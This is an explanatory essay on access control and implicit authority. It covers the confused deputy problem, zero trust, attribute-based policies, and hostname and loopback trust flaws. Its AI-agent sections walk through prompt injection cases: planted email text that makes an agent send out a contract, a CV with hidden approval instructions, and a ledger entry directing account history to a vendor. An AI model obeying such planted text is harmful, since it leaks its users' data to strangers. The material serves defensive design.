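# Implicit Authority in Access Decisions: Why Hostnames, User Agents, Model Identity, Prompt Text and Past Approvals Should Not Grant Permissions

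## Access decisions and where a program's authority comes from

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may do what to which data. A bank's website uses it to show Alice her own balance but not Bob's, and a laptop uses it to let a word processor save a letter but not overwrite the operating system. Most such decisions rest on rules that someone deliberately wrote. Some also rest on signals that nobody put in the rules, such as the name of the machine a request seems to come from, the name a client program gives itself, a sentence that an AI system has read, or an approval that somebody gave last week for a different job. Permission that depends on such a signal is *implicit authority*. If a signal isn't in the rules, probably nobody has taken responsibility for protecting it either, and a stranger can often forge or inherit it.

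In an access decision, the *subject* is the person or program whose request is being considered, the *action* is what the subject wants to do, and the *resource* is what the subject wants to do it to. Authenticating and authorizing sound alike and are often confused. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines *authenticating* as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and *authorizing* as granting access to certain information. A correct password is evidence that the person at the keyboard is Alice, but not that Alice may read account 123.

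### One request, there and back

Larger systems usually split the work between two components. The *policy engine* holds the rules and decides whether an action is allowed. The *enforcement point* stands in front of the resource and carries out only the actions that the policy engine allows. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) gives a standard format for the messages between them, and one of its sample requests shows how little information a decision needs.

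Suppose Alice has signed in to her bank and opens the page for account 123. The enforcement point holds her request and writes a short structured message that gives the subject (the user alice@example.com), the action ("can_read") and the resource (account 123). The message may also include context, such as the time of day or where the request came from. The policy engine compares the message with its rules, one of which might be that account holders may read their own accounts, and returns true or false. The enforcement point lets the request through if the answer is true, and the standard forbids it to do so if the answer is false. An error in working out the answer also counts as false, which engineers call *failing closed*.

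Gazitt and colleagues note that many policy engines keep no state of their own and rely on the enforcement point to pass in every attribute the policy uses, such as department, group membership, device identifier and IP address. The engine therefore can't tell whether the enforcement point read an IP address from the network connection or copied it from a field the client filled in, because it receives the same string either way.

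Access decisions can still legitimately use context. Under the US government's definition of *attribute-based access control* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), a system decides whether to authorize a request by evaluating attributes of the subject, the object and the operation, and in some cases conditions in the environment, against policy. But somebody has to decide which attributes count and where each one comes from.

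How a protection system should behave when its designers make mistakes is an older question. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles, of which three matter most here:

- *Fail-safe defaults.* The normal state is no access, and the rules identify the conditions that allow it. The reasoning is about how errors come to light. If a designer forgets to grant something, the system refuses a legitimate user, and people find the mistake quickly. If a designer forgets to forbid something, the access simply works, and perhaps nobody ever notices.
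- *Complete mediation.* The system checks every access to every object. For this it needs a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. The principle also casts doubt on any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority behind that result may have changed.
- *Least privilege.* Every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges that will do the job. That limits the damage from an accident, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

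Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be fine, but it deserves careful review.

### Ambient authority and Hardy's compiler

Ordinary operating systems are looser than policy engines, which have an explicit list of inputs. For example, when a user types letter.txt into a program that counts words, the program passes that name to the operating system's "open" function without any key, ticket or password. The operating system looks up which user's account the program runs under, finds that this account may read letter.txt, and opens the file. The program could open the user's tax return the same way, even though it doesn't need that file to count the words in the letter.

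In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the term *ambient authority* for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens by itself when the right person walks up. Ambient authority is convenient and does little harm when an honest program works for one person on that person's own files, but it is riskier when a program works for two parties at once.

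Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes such a program. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. Tymshare kept a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a system directory named SYSX. Any customer could run the compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler was meant to use the customer's authority when it wrote that file.

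The engineers then made the compiler collect statistics on which parts of the language people used and write them to the file (SYSX)STAT. An ordinary customer's authority did not cover that file, so the engineers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its home directory, SYSX. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL.

A customer learned the name (SYSX)BILL and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler held the home files license. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

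No check failed. The system had one question to settle, whether this compiler could write in this directory, and the answer was yes. The customer's own rights would have ruled the request out. But nothing in the request recorded that this particular write was on the customer's behalf while the statistics were on the company's. Hardy's name for a program in this position is a *confused deputy*: it has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority leads it to use it for them. (Many later retellings, including the one by Miller and colleagues, simplify the plot and give the compiler direct access to the billing file. The moral survives.)

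Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to want that. It could refuse the name SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might well want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL in particular, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler each time a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy was most struck that the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong only later, when somebody else granted the license. To notice the problem, the programmers would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler writes a file.

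Tymshare patched the system by adding an operation that let a program "switch hats", or declare before each request which of its two authorities it meant to use. Under the customer's authority, the request to open (SYSX)BILL would fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority did not involve files. The rule for when a program could open a file had meanwhile grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors".

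### Access lists and capabilities

Hardy left readers the exercise of showing that access lists do not solve this problem. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines an *access control list* as a list of the principals (roughly, users or programs that count as users) authorized to use some object. Suppose Tymshare replaces the blanket license with a separate list for each file in SYSX. The compiler is on the list for STAT but not the one for BILL.

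The billing records are now safe, which is an example of least privilege. But a customer can still type (SYSX)STAT as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler will overwrite the statistics because it is on that file's list. If the system instead judged every write by the customer's rights, the compiler could not record statistics unless every customer were on the list for STAT, and then any customer could damage the file directly. The list can specify who may write to which file, but not the purpose of the write.

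A *capability* is an unforgeable token that both identifies an object and carries the right to act on it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and uses it to write statistics. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it, and the compiler uses that capability to write the output. A customer with no right to the billing file, (SYSX)BILL, has no capability for it and cannot make the compiler write debugging output there by supplying its name.

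Something close to this is possible on an ordinary Unix machine. In *The Confused Deputy*, a UT Austin lecture, the program that launches the compiler opens the debug file itself, under its own limited authority. It gives the compiler only a *file descriptor*, a number that stands for the open file. The compiler cannot gain access to a new file by guessing another number. Miller and colleagues say file descriptors are almost capabilities.

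Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities are safer than access lists in a running system. The standard objection is that the two schemes record the same facts: in a table of permissions with a row for every subject and a column for every file, access lists are the columns and capabilities are the rows. Miller and colleagues reply that this equivalence holds only if the table never changes. In a running system with access lists, a file's name and the right to use it are passed separately, so one party can choose the name while another party's right opens the file, as happened with the compiler at Tymshare. A capability combines the name and the right. The Tymshare case seems to support their argument, though they acknowledge that a program that holds several capabilities and tries each until one works can still become a confused deputy.

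Hardy's wider claims warrant more caution. He was senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind a capability-based operating system, and he gave no figures to support his remarks that such systems were smaller than their rivals and ran very well. Mainstream operating systems took a different approach. Miller and colleagues classify file permissions in both Unix and Windows NT as ambient authority.

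### An AI agent as a deputy

An AI agent is a language model with the means to act. The model itself produces only text, one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, predicting each token from the text so far. The *harness* is ordinary software around the model that builds its input and acts on its output. *Tools* are the operations the harness makes available, such as searching a mailbox or editing a file. To use one, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request with the tool's name and inputs, and the harness runs it. *Credentials* are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let the harness act on a user's account with a mail provider or a bank.

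Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface to tools held by separate programs called MCP servers. An MCP server often stands between the agent and an outside service. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification warns, in a section on Hardy's problem, that attackers can exploit servers in that position.

Text can turn into an action. For example, Dana asks her agent to summarise the morning's mail. The agent has one tool that reads mail and one that sends it, and both use Dana's credentials.

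1. The harness gives the model Dana's request and a description of the two tools.
2. The model writes a tool call to fetch new mail. The harness runs it, and the mail server permits it, because Dana may read her own mail.
3. One message comes from a stranger and includes a sentence in the form of an instruction: forward a certain contract to an outside address. The harness adds the message to the model's input with all the others.
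4. The model writes a tool call that sends the contract to that address.
5. The harness runs the call. The mail server finds that the credentials are valid and that Dana may send mail, and the contract goes out.

This is *prompt injection*, in which someone tries to steer an agent by planting text in material it will read. The assumption that Dana wants any tool call made with Dana's credentials failed here, because a stranger could steer the agent without authenticating to anything.

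Step 4 may not happen, because the model may treat the sentence as content to summarize, as developers train models to do. But in this set-up only the model's reading of the email can keep the stranger from getting the contract, since the mail server would respond the same way in either case.

This closely resembles the Tymshare case, with Dana's credentials in place of the home files license and the stranger's sentence in place of the file name. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends the same comparison, and its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In SQL injection, an old attack on databases, text from a web form runs as part of a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, but a language model offers no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over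 growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's explanation that the model handles neither "data" nor "instructions", only a next token, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable. The Record gives the example of a CV with hidden words that tell a screening system to approve the candidate for interview.

The Record also reports the view that the traditional ways of fixing a confused deputy do not apply to language models. That seems right about the model itself but too strong for the system as a whole, because the harness and the mail server are ordinary programs. If Dana's agent had held a credential that only allowed reading mail, step 5 would have failed whatever the model wrote. Least privilege alone does not help much when a job needs both reading and sending.

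### Implicit authority

Whether the contract left Dana's mailbox depended on a sentence in somebody else's email, though no policy lists the wording of incoming mail as a reason to send out contracts. Implicit authority is permission that depends on a signal the policy does not declare. A *declared property* is a named input of the policy, with a stated meaning and a stated source that the policy's owner trusts to supply it. Anything else that reaches the decision is an *undeclared signal*. The rule against implicit authority is that only declared properties may affect the decision.

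The same value can be either a declared property or an undeclared signal. An IP address is a declared property if the policy names it, defines what it stands for, and requires the enforcement point to read it from the connection. It is an undeclared signal if a developer added a shortcut that skips the login page for addresses that start with certain digits, and the policy doesn't mention this use of the address.

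Implicit authority overlaps with ambient authority but is distinct from it. A program's ambient authority becomes implicit authority for anyone who can steer the program. Tymshare's home files license was a deliberate grant, and the operating system applied it exactly as written. But the rules didn't take into account on whose behalf the compiler was writing, so a customer gained a right that nobody had given them.

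*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes a similar argument for network security. It advises organisations to grant no implicit trust to a device or account based solely on its network location or ownership. Location can still be one of several inputs to an access decision. The guidance counts applications and other non-human entities among the subjects that a system must authenticate and authorize.

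Five signals often end up granting permission in this way. Each carries some information, and an administrator may have good reason to log it. The table shows what each signal establishes by itself and who can set or change it.

| Signal | What it really shows | Who can set or alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname | The name that a machine reports or that a lookup returns for its address. It does not identify the person or program behind the request. | Whoever administers the machine or the name records. An intruder who takes over the machine inherits its name. |
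| User agent | The text that a client program sends to describe itself. | Whoever writes or configures the client, or composes the request by hand. |
| Model identity | Which model the harness is configured to report, or which name the model gives when someone asks. Neither shows whom the agent is working for. | The operator of the harness. Text in the model's input can also change the name the model gives. |
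| Prompt text | That certain words were in the model's input. The words alone do not show who wrote them. | The developer, the user, and the author of any page, message or file that the agent reads. |
| Past approval | That someone once said yes to some request, under the conditions of that moment. | The person who approved, and any software that stores, summarises or reuses the record. |

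## The rule that only declared properties decide

One rule covers all five signals. Call the declared properties of a request x, and call everything else that reaches the decision s: headers, hostnames, stray sentences, remembered approvals. D is the decision, which comes out as permit or deny. A system obeys the rule when

D(x, s) = D(x, s′) for every s and every s′.

Two requests with the same declared properties always get the same answer, even if they differ in other ways. If Alice may read account 123 from one browser, she may read it from any other, unless the policy lists the browser among its inputs. A single pair of requests with the same declared properties but different answers is enough to show a breach, because something outside the policy must be affecting the decision.

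When a policy satisfies the equation, a reviewer who reads it knows everything that can change the answer and can argue about whether it should. The policy can still be a bad one. "Permit everything" satisfies the equation, since an answer that never changes can't depend on s, and so does a policy that lets every salesperson delete the payroll. An author whose policy violates the equation by relying on the user agent could also remove the violation by adding the user agent to the list of inputs, but the string would be just as easy to forge as before. A declared property therefore needs a stated meaning and a trusted source as well as a name.

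### An agent asks to delete a table

Suppose Priya, a data engineer, tells an agent to clean up after a test. The agent searches the company's databases, finds a table called orders_copy and writes a tool call to delete it. Deletions are hard to undo, so the company's policy uses seven declared properties.

| Property | What it means | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Whom the agent is working for | The company's sign-in service |
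| Agent | Which registered agent is running | The credential that the company issued to the harness |
| Task | The job for which somebody started this run | A record made when the run began |
| Action | Delete, as opposed to read or add rows | The enforcement point, from the command it is about to run |
| Table | The table's permanent identifier | The database |
| Environment | Whether the table holds test data or live data | A label that the table's owner sets in the company's inventory |
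| Approval | Whether the table's owner has agreed to this deletion | The company's approval service |

Under the policy, an agent may delete a table of test data if its task includes clean-up and the person it works for could delete the table herself. For live data, the table's owner must also have approved the deletion.

Then a developer connects the policy to the databases. Looking up labels in the inventory is slow, and many of the older tables have no labels. But every test server's hostname starts with "test-", so the developer writes a small function that returns "test" as the environment for any hostname with that prefix. The function is correct for every server the company has that day, and most reviewers would probably approve it.

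Some months later, an administrator gives a live database a second name, test-orders, to rehearse a migration. Priya's agent connects under that name. The function reports a test environment, and the policy engine permits the agent to delete live orders. Under the database's usual name, the same request from the same person would have needed the owner's approval.

Nobody would find this mistake by reading the policy or by testing the policy engine on its own. The engine receives "test" in one case and "live" in the other, so if x means what the engine receives, x has changed and the equation holds. The breach appears only if x means the values that the stated sources would have given. The inventory has one label for this table, whichever name the agent used to reach it, so x is the same both times and the decisions differ only because the hostname does. The rule therefore has to cover the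 whole path from the source of each property to the decision, including any small functions along the way.

### The case for context

A serious objection from security engineers is that good access control depends on context. A correct password typed on a company laptop at 10 a.m. is better evidence of a legitimate user than the same password typed on an unknown machine at 3 a.m., and a system that ignores this will let in more people with stolen passwords. The field has moved towards using more contextual information for about two decades, and a rule that excluded it would be a step back.

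Attribute-based access control grew out of this kind of complaint. Hu and colleagues describe two problems with older methods. Users accumulate privileges when nobody removes old entries from an access list. Roles such as "manager" or "analyst" are easier to administer than access lists, but they work poorly for rules that depend on several facts. If access to medical records depends on a nurse's location and whether she has had recent privacy training, administrators end up creating a role for each combination, a problem known as "role explosion".

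With attributes, the system decides whether to allow access when the request arrives. For example, Nancy Smith is a nurse practitioner in the cardiology department, a folder holds the medical records of heart patients, and a rule lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view such records. Nancy can view the folder without anyone adding her to a list. If she moves to another department, someone changes her department attribute and her access ends without any edit to the rule.

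All of this is consistent with the equation. Hu and colleagues require every attribute to have a name, a definition and a set of allowed values. They also assign each attribute an authority. The security office might be responsible for clearances, and the human resources department for names. Nancy's department is context and also part of x.

Zero trust goes further by making the subject's past behaviour and the device's current state part of the decision. Rose and colleagues want a dynamic policy that may take account of the software versions on a device, its network location, the time of the request, and how far the subject's behaviour departs from its usual pattern. They warn against treating every later request as equally valid once somebody has signed in. They compare this to an airport boarding area, where everyone past the security checkpoint has the same level of trust. Zero trust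 makes that area as small as possible by moving the checks closer to each resource. A preliminary draft of NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2022) turns the idea into a working procedure that checks the requester's identity and role, the device's health and credentials, and the sensitivity of the resource at the time of access.

A history of requests can reveal problems that no single request does. Rose and colleagues imagine an employee in human resources who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day. Each request is legitimate on its own, even the 101st. A system that remembers earlier requests can raise an alert when the count passes 100, because someone may have stolen the account and be copying the files.

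In 2026 Cloudflare published Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design that applies this thinking to AI agents. It argues that controls designed for people fail unnoticed with agents. An agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can read a table and send it away before a control tuned to human speed has finished sampling. The model therefore checks every action against the agent's identity, the task somebody authorized it to perform, and the sensitive resources it has already accessed during that run.

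First, a person writes a template for a kind of task, such as "reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel". When a run starts, the system takes only the permissions that appear both in the template and in the authority of the person and the agent service behind the run, then applies any limits set by the data owners. This sets a ceiling on the run's permissions, which the agent's actions can lower but never raise. Under what Silverlock calls the *Trust Ratchet*, when the agent touches data that the policy marks as protected, the system removes permissions that the policy listed in advance, and only a newly authorized task can have them back.

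Silverlock works through the example of a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night. At the start of a run, the agent's ceiling includes the report, the two ledgers, a support operation for contacting the vendor, and one fixed kind of message to the finance team. The report is protected, so the harness withholds it from the model until the system has closed the routes to the processor and to vendor support. One ledger entry contains planted text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness refuses because that route is now closed. A policy that looked only at the agent, the action and the resource would have allowed the attempt, because the support operation was in the ceiling when the run began. The example was not tested on a running system, but it shows why access decisions should take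 an agent's history into account.

### When context may count

The objection is right about context, and the rule can accommodate it. Context belongs in x as long as the policy names it, a trusted source supplies it, and it is bound to the request being decided.

Naming a piece of context includes defining it. "Healthy device" could mean that the laptop has last month's security updates, that its disk is encrypted, or that nobody has reported it stolen. Until the policy specifies one meaning, each developer who needs the value will choose their own, and two enforcement points may classify the same laptop differently.

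Whether a source deserves trust depends on the property. Human resources knows who works in cardiology but doesn't know which laptops are up to date. The party that wants access generally shouldn't supply the facts that justify it. Rose and colleagues apply this to devices, arguing that an organisation should recognise its own machines by credentials it issued, not by details it can't authenticate, such as the hardware address a network card reports, which an intruder can fake. The equivalent mistake for an agent would be to rely on the model's own report of its task. Silverlock won't accept a model's own account as authoritative evidence even in the activity log, since an attacker can influence that account through the same text that influences the agent's actions.

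Binding is the condition people most easily forget, because the fact in question may be true, but of something else. Suppose the owner of orders_copy approves its deletion, and the harness then runs a command that deletes orders. The approval is real and comes from the right person, but it covers only orders_copy. Silverlock's remedy is to build one complete description of the operation, including the resource, the recipient and every argument that affects its scope, and then freeze it. The policy engine decides on this frozen description, and the software that carries out the action uses the same one.

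Existing standards don't do all of this. One called DPoP ties an access token to the client's secret key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it. The client proves that it holds the key for each web request. That proof covers the type of request and the address but, as Silverlock points out, not the body of the request or a tool's arguments, which could well contain the name of the table in Priya's case.

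Facts about people can also become separated from the request they belonged to. Silverlock describes an agent that serves a whole team, in which Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. If the agent works out an answer for Alice and the system stores it and reuses it for Bob, that is "an authorization bug, not a performance optimization". Silverlock doesn't claim to have solved access control for shared agents. Its model covers only runs with a single authority, fixed before the run starts.

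Labels on data need the same care. Hu and colleagues describe attaching them with a digital signature so that later changes to a label can be detected. They also suggest recording how fresh a value is, which matters when values can change within hours. For example, a device that passed its health check in the morning may have picked up malicious software by the afternoon.

The hostname in Priya's case fails on all three counts. The policy doesn't mention it. The administrator who chose it was naming a machine and had no responsibility for classifying the data. And the name belongs to a server, while the request concerns one table on it.

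### Signals that may only take permission away

Much useful evidence can't meet the three conditions. A strange user agent or a suspicious sentence in a prompt may be the only early sign of an attack, so it would be wasteful to ignore it. The usual compromise is a narrowing rule, under which an unverified signal can be used to remove permission but never to add it.

Strictly speaking this relaxes the equation, since s can now change the answer. But it can do so in one direction only. Let D(x) be the decision on the declared properties alone, and let N(s) be a filter that either objects to the other signals or doesn't. The final decision is

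F(x, s) = permit only if D(x) permits and N(s) does not object.

F never permits anything that D(x) would have refused, however an attacker arranges s. In Priya's company, a filter could stop a deletion because the agent has just read a web page that seems to contain a planted instruction, but no web page could cause a deletion that the policy denies.

Under this arrangement, a caller who controls the signal can avoid the block by changing it. A rule that blocks a particular user agent stops only callers who keep sending that string, because callers write it themselves. A filter for planted instructions will miss any that are worded in a way it doesn't cover. If a caller can choose s freely and can find a value that passes the filter, F gives the same answer as D(x). So whatever the policy would permit without the block has to be acceptable.

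In *PTaCL*, a proposed language for writing access policies, Crampton and Morisset (2011) describe an attribute hiding attack, in which a caller gains access by leaving information out of a request. For example, company A lets its workers read a confidential file unless they also work for its competitor B. A woman who works for both should be refused, but she gets the file if she can keep B out of her request. Crampton and Morisset would require any request for a confidential file to include some information about employers. This would catch a caller who gives none, but not the woman who names only A.

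In *Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance*, Griesmayer and Morisset (2013) show the problem precisely with an even smaller example. An organisation whose members are all French, Austrian or both wants to stop Austrians from reviewing a document that an Austrian submitted. It could deny Austrians and allow everyone else, or allow the French and deny everyone else. The two policies give the same result for anyone who has one nationality and declares it, but they can differ when someone has both nationalities or hides one.

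| Nationalities in the request | Deny Austrians, otherwise allow | Allow the French, otherwise deny |
|---|---|---|
| French | Allow | Allow |
| Austrian | Deny | Deny |
| French and Austrian | Deny | Allow |
| None given | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

Under the policy that denies Austrians, a reviewer who is both French and Austrian is refused if she discloses both nationalities but gets access if she discloses only the French one. Griesmayer and Morisset call a policy *resistant* if adding information to a request it allows never changes that answer. Of the two policies, only the one that allows the French is resistant.

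Failing closed helps in the case in the bottom row, where the caller gives no nationality. Both policies return an inconclusive answer, and an enforcement point that treats "inconclusive" as "deny" will deny her access. It doesn't help when the caller gives only her French nationality, because nothing in that request looks incomplete.

The organisation wanted to keep Austrians out, but the resistant policy admits the dual national, who is Austrian, even when she hides nothing. Resistance also covers only missing information. Someone who can falsely claim to be French defeats the resistant policy, and only a trusted source for nationality would stop her. Common tools don't rule out unsafe policies either. *Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) cites a result by Tschantz and Krishnamurthi that in XACML 2.0, a version of perhaps the best-known policy language,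 removing information from a request can improve the answer.

The same pattern appears in policies for agents. Databricks, a data platform company, publishes a sample policy that pauses an agent and asks the user to confirm when the agent tries to write something on their behalf. The policy checks for three tool names, for creating an issue, pushing files and merging a code change, and allows everything else. All its inputs are visible, which is a merit, but a tool that writes data under a fourth name would run without confirmation unless another policy caught it. For deleting tables, a safer version would list the tools that may run without confirmation and ask about the rest.

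It can also be hard to tell whether a signal narrows access. The rule "permit, but ask for a second proof of identity if the device is unfamiliar" seems to use the signal to remove permission, while "ask for a second proof of identity, but skip it if the device is familiar" seems to use it to add permission. Because the two rules give the same answer in every case, their wording can't settle the question. The company has to consider whether it could accept a caller getting in with only a password by convincingly imitating a familiar device.

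Narrowing has drawbacks even when it works. Anyone who can trigger the filter can stop legitimate work, for example by planting suspicious text in a document that they know an agent has to read. Silverlock accepts that a broad ratchet will deny harmless actions along with malicious ones, especially while the labels on data are coarse. Wrongly refusing to delete a table does little harm, but wrongly refusing an agent that is restoring a failed hospital system might do much more.

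### Risk scores and inferred intent

The two sides can mostly agree up to this point, but they still disagree about inputs that a system calculates from many weak signals. Even if a policy declares such an input by name and trusted software calculates it, an attacker can still influence the result.

Rose and colleagues distinguish two ways to combine evidence. A criteria-based system lists requirements for each resource and grants access only if the request meets all of them. A score-based system weights each source of evidence, adds up the results, and grants access if the total exceeds a threshold. They see advantages in scoring, particularly when it includes recent history, because it adapts to changing conditions faster than administrators can rewrite fixed rules.

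Suppose a company grants access to requests that score at least 70 points. A correct password is worth 40, a company laptop 25, a familiar network 20 and normal working hours 15. An intruder who uses a stolen password on his own computer during office hours scores 55 and is refused. If he sends the same request through a hacked printer on the office network, he scores 75 and gets in. Location made the difference and made up for the missing laptop, although the company never decided to let people in because of where they were. It may even have followed the advice not to grant trust based *solely* on location, since the password and the hour also counted. If the company had required a company laptop, the printer would not have helped him.

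The equation doesn't rule this out. If the score is a declared property, two requests with the same score get the same answer, as the rule requires, but the undeclared signals have already gone into the score before the policy engine receives it. Rose and colleagues note that the weights may belong to a proprietary algorithm, in which case the policy's owner may be unable to find out which signal decided the outcome. A policy could require each input to the score to meet the three conditions separately, but the score would then lose many of the weak signals that made it attractive.

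Scores that learn from behaviour have a further weakness, because the attacker can supply some of the behaviour. Someone who copies 90 staff records a day stays under the alert at 100. Silverlock similarly points out that an attacker can repeat denied requests until they look routine. Partly for this reason, the Agent Access Model uses such evidence only to propose changes for a person to review, and approved changes apply to future tasks, not the one in progress.

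Google has put more weight on judging each action as it happens. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a system in which risk signals can start an automatic investigation, which can lead to the user being asked for more proof or losing access immediately. InfoQ (2026) summarises the approach as a combination of fixed policies with dynamic controls for riskier situations, applied to individual actions by both people and AI agents. Google reports that early internal versions have improved its detection of access abuse. This is weak evidence for anyone else because Google is assessing its own system, but the gain is plausible because a fixed rule can't detect that someone is misusing permissions they really have.

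Investigations and cut-offs take permission away, so they fit the narrowing rule and are not in dispute. Silverlock says that the two designs fit together because Beyond Zero puts a reasoning engine behind each decision and the Agent Access Model limits what that engine has to judge. The remaining dispute is whether a reassuring score should ever permit something that the declared properties would not.

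Inferred intent raises the same issue more sharply. The system, often with the help of a language model, infers what the user or agent is trying to do and allows the actions that seem to fit. Priya asked for a clean-up and orders_copy looks like a leftover, so she seems to want it deleted. But much of the evidence about intent is text, and some of that text may come from strangers. Silverlock allows inferred intent to inform a risk decision but warns that an attacker can shape it through the same text that manipulates the agent. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* (2025) goes further, calling it a category error to use a language model as a policy engine and holding that authorization must be deterministic and happen before the model sees any data.

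Determinism alone wouldn't be enough. A model that always gives the same answer to the same text could still give a different answer when a stranger adds a sentence, and the equation is about that kind of change. The added sentence might lead to a deleted table if intent can grant permissions, but if intent can only narrow them, the worst outcome is that the sentence fails to trigger a refusal.

A real drawback of the stricter position is that somebody has to write down in advance what each task needs, and Silverlock concedes that policy owners may grant too much to avoid support requests. A template that lets a clean-up agent delete any table in the company still satisfies the equation. A system that guessed at Priya's intent might well have stopped the agent before it reached the live orders.

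## Hostnames, network addresses and environment names

Priya's company ran into trouble because a developer assumed that a hostname showed what data was behind it. Programmers have relied on location like this for decades. In the 1980s, many Unix machines let users log in without a password if they connected from a trusted computer.

### The Berkeley trust files

4.2BSD, a version of Unix from Berkeley, let people run commands on another machine over the network, and two kinds of file determined who could skip the password. An administrator listed trusted machines in hosts.equiv, and users could list more in a .rhosts file in their own home directories. OpenBSD's manual page *hosts.equiv, .rhosts* describes a format in which each line names a host and optionally a user, and a plus sign stands for every host.

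Suppose a machine called lab1 trusts lab2, and Alice, who is logged in to lab2, asks lab1 to run a command.

1. The request reaches lab1 in packets that carry a source address. The sending machine writes that address.
2. lab1 looks up the name for the address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of machine names. Whoever runs that part of the directory supplies the answer.
3. lab1 looks for the name in hosts.equiv, which its own administrator wrote.
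4. lab1 reads Alice's username from the connection and runs the command under her account. lab2 supplies the username.

Only step 3 relies on something that lab1 controls. At step 2, an attacker who controls the remote system can probably make DNS return a false name, as UnixWorld Online's *Internet Security* column warned. lab1 can detect the false name with another lookup, from the name back to its addresses. This check assumes that the address from step 1 is genuine, and it doesn't help at step 4, where lab1 has to trust that lab2 checked who Alice is.

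Morris (1985), in *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software*, showed that a packet's source address could be forged. The source host fills in its own address, and neither Berkeley's software nor the network protocol provided a way to determine where a packet really came from. The server's reply contains a number that the caller must acknowledge. A forger never sees this reply because it goes to the address in the packet, but Berkeley's software chose the numbers so predictably that a forger could work out the missing one.

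TCP sequence numbers were there to keep packets in order. About fifteen years after his 1989 paper on weaknesses in TCP/IP, Bellovin wrote in *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"* that the architectural flaw was to assume the numbers had security properties, which nobody had ever guaranteed. He had also seen a new workstation at Bell Labs take the gateway's address by accident, after someone plugged it into the wrong network and its software found no server to assign it an address. Bellovin reasoned that somebody could do the same thing on purpose.

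By 1996 forged addresses had become a serious threat. In *Defending Against Sequence Number Attacks*, published by the IETF, the internet's main standards body, Bellovin called cryptographic authentication the right answer. As a simpler measure in the meantime, he proposed making sequence numbers hard to guess. Many systems now choose them at random. A completed connection is therefore better evidence than it used to be that the caller can receive traffic at the address it claims, but it still doesn't identify the caller.

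A trust file declares its inputs, since anyone can open hosts.equiv and read which machines it trusts, but it has no trusted source for the machine's name or the username. It also matters who writes the file. */etc/hosts.equiv verses $HOME/.rhosts* (Greco, 1990) quotes a discussion in which Bellovin described hosts.equiv as the administrator's "presumably informed" decision, usually to trust machines under the same person's control, and .rhosts as a user's decision, often to trust a machine that didn't deserve it. Greco replied that neither was absolutely safe.

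Sometimes a machine trusts other hosts by default, without anyone deciding that it should. Bates (1989), in *Insecure Default of hosts.equiv*, discussed a report that Sun's systems came with a hosts.equiv file containing a single plus sign, which makes the machine trust every host. His own site had terminal servers that asked for no password and let anyone connect to other machines by remote login under any name they chose. A machine with Sun's default would have trusted those servers.

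### Requests from the machine itself

Every computer has a loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1, which it uses to talk to itself. Ordinary networks don't carry traffic from this address, so a connection from it starts on the same machine. Developers often also assume that only the machine's owner can make such connections, so they don't require a password for them.

A reverse proxy breaks this assumption without forging anything. It is a server that accepts outside requests and passes them to a program behind it. People use one to add encryption, for example, or to reach a home service from a phone. Suppose the proxy and the program run on the same machine, and a stranger sends a request.

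1. The stranger's computer connects to the proxy, which sees the stranger's real address.
2. The proxy opens a new connection to the program at 127.0.0.1 and copies the request into it.
3. The program asks the operating system where this connection came from, and the correct answer is 127.0.0.1.

When a stranger's request comes through a proxy, the program sees the proxy's real address instead of the stranger's. Proxies usually pass on the original address in a *header* (a labelled line of text in a web request) such as X-Forwarded-For. But callers can write that header too, so the program can rely on it only if the request came through a proxy that replaces any value the caller wrote.

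Several versions of this problem turned up in 2026 in OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects AI agents to messaging services through a component called the Gateway. Its optional BlueBubbles plugin receives iMessage events through a *webhook*, a web address that one program uses to notify another of an event. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), an entry for a publicly reported software flaw, describes how the webhook treated every request from a loopback address as authenticated. With a proxy in front, that included requests from strangers, so they could insert fake messages without the password. An agent acts on the messages it receives, so a fake message might well influence what it does.

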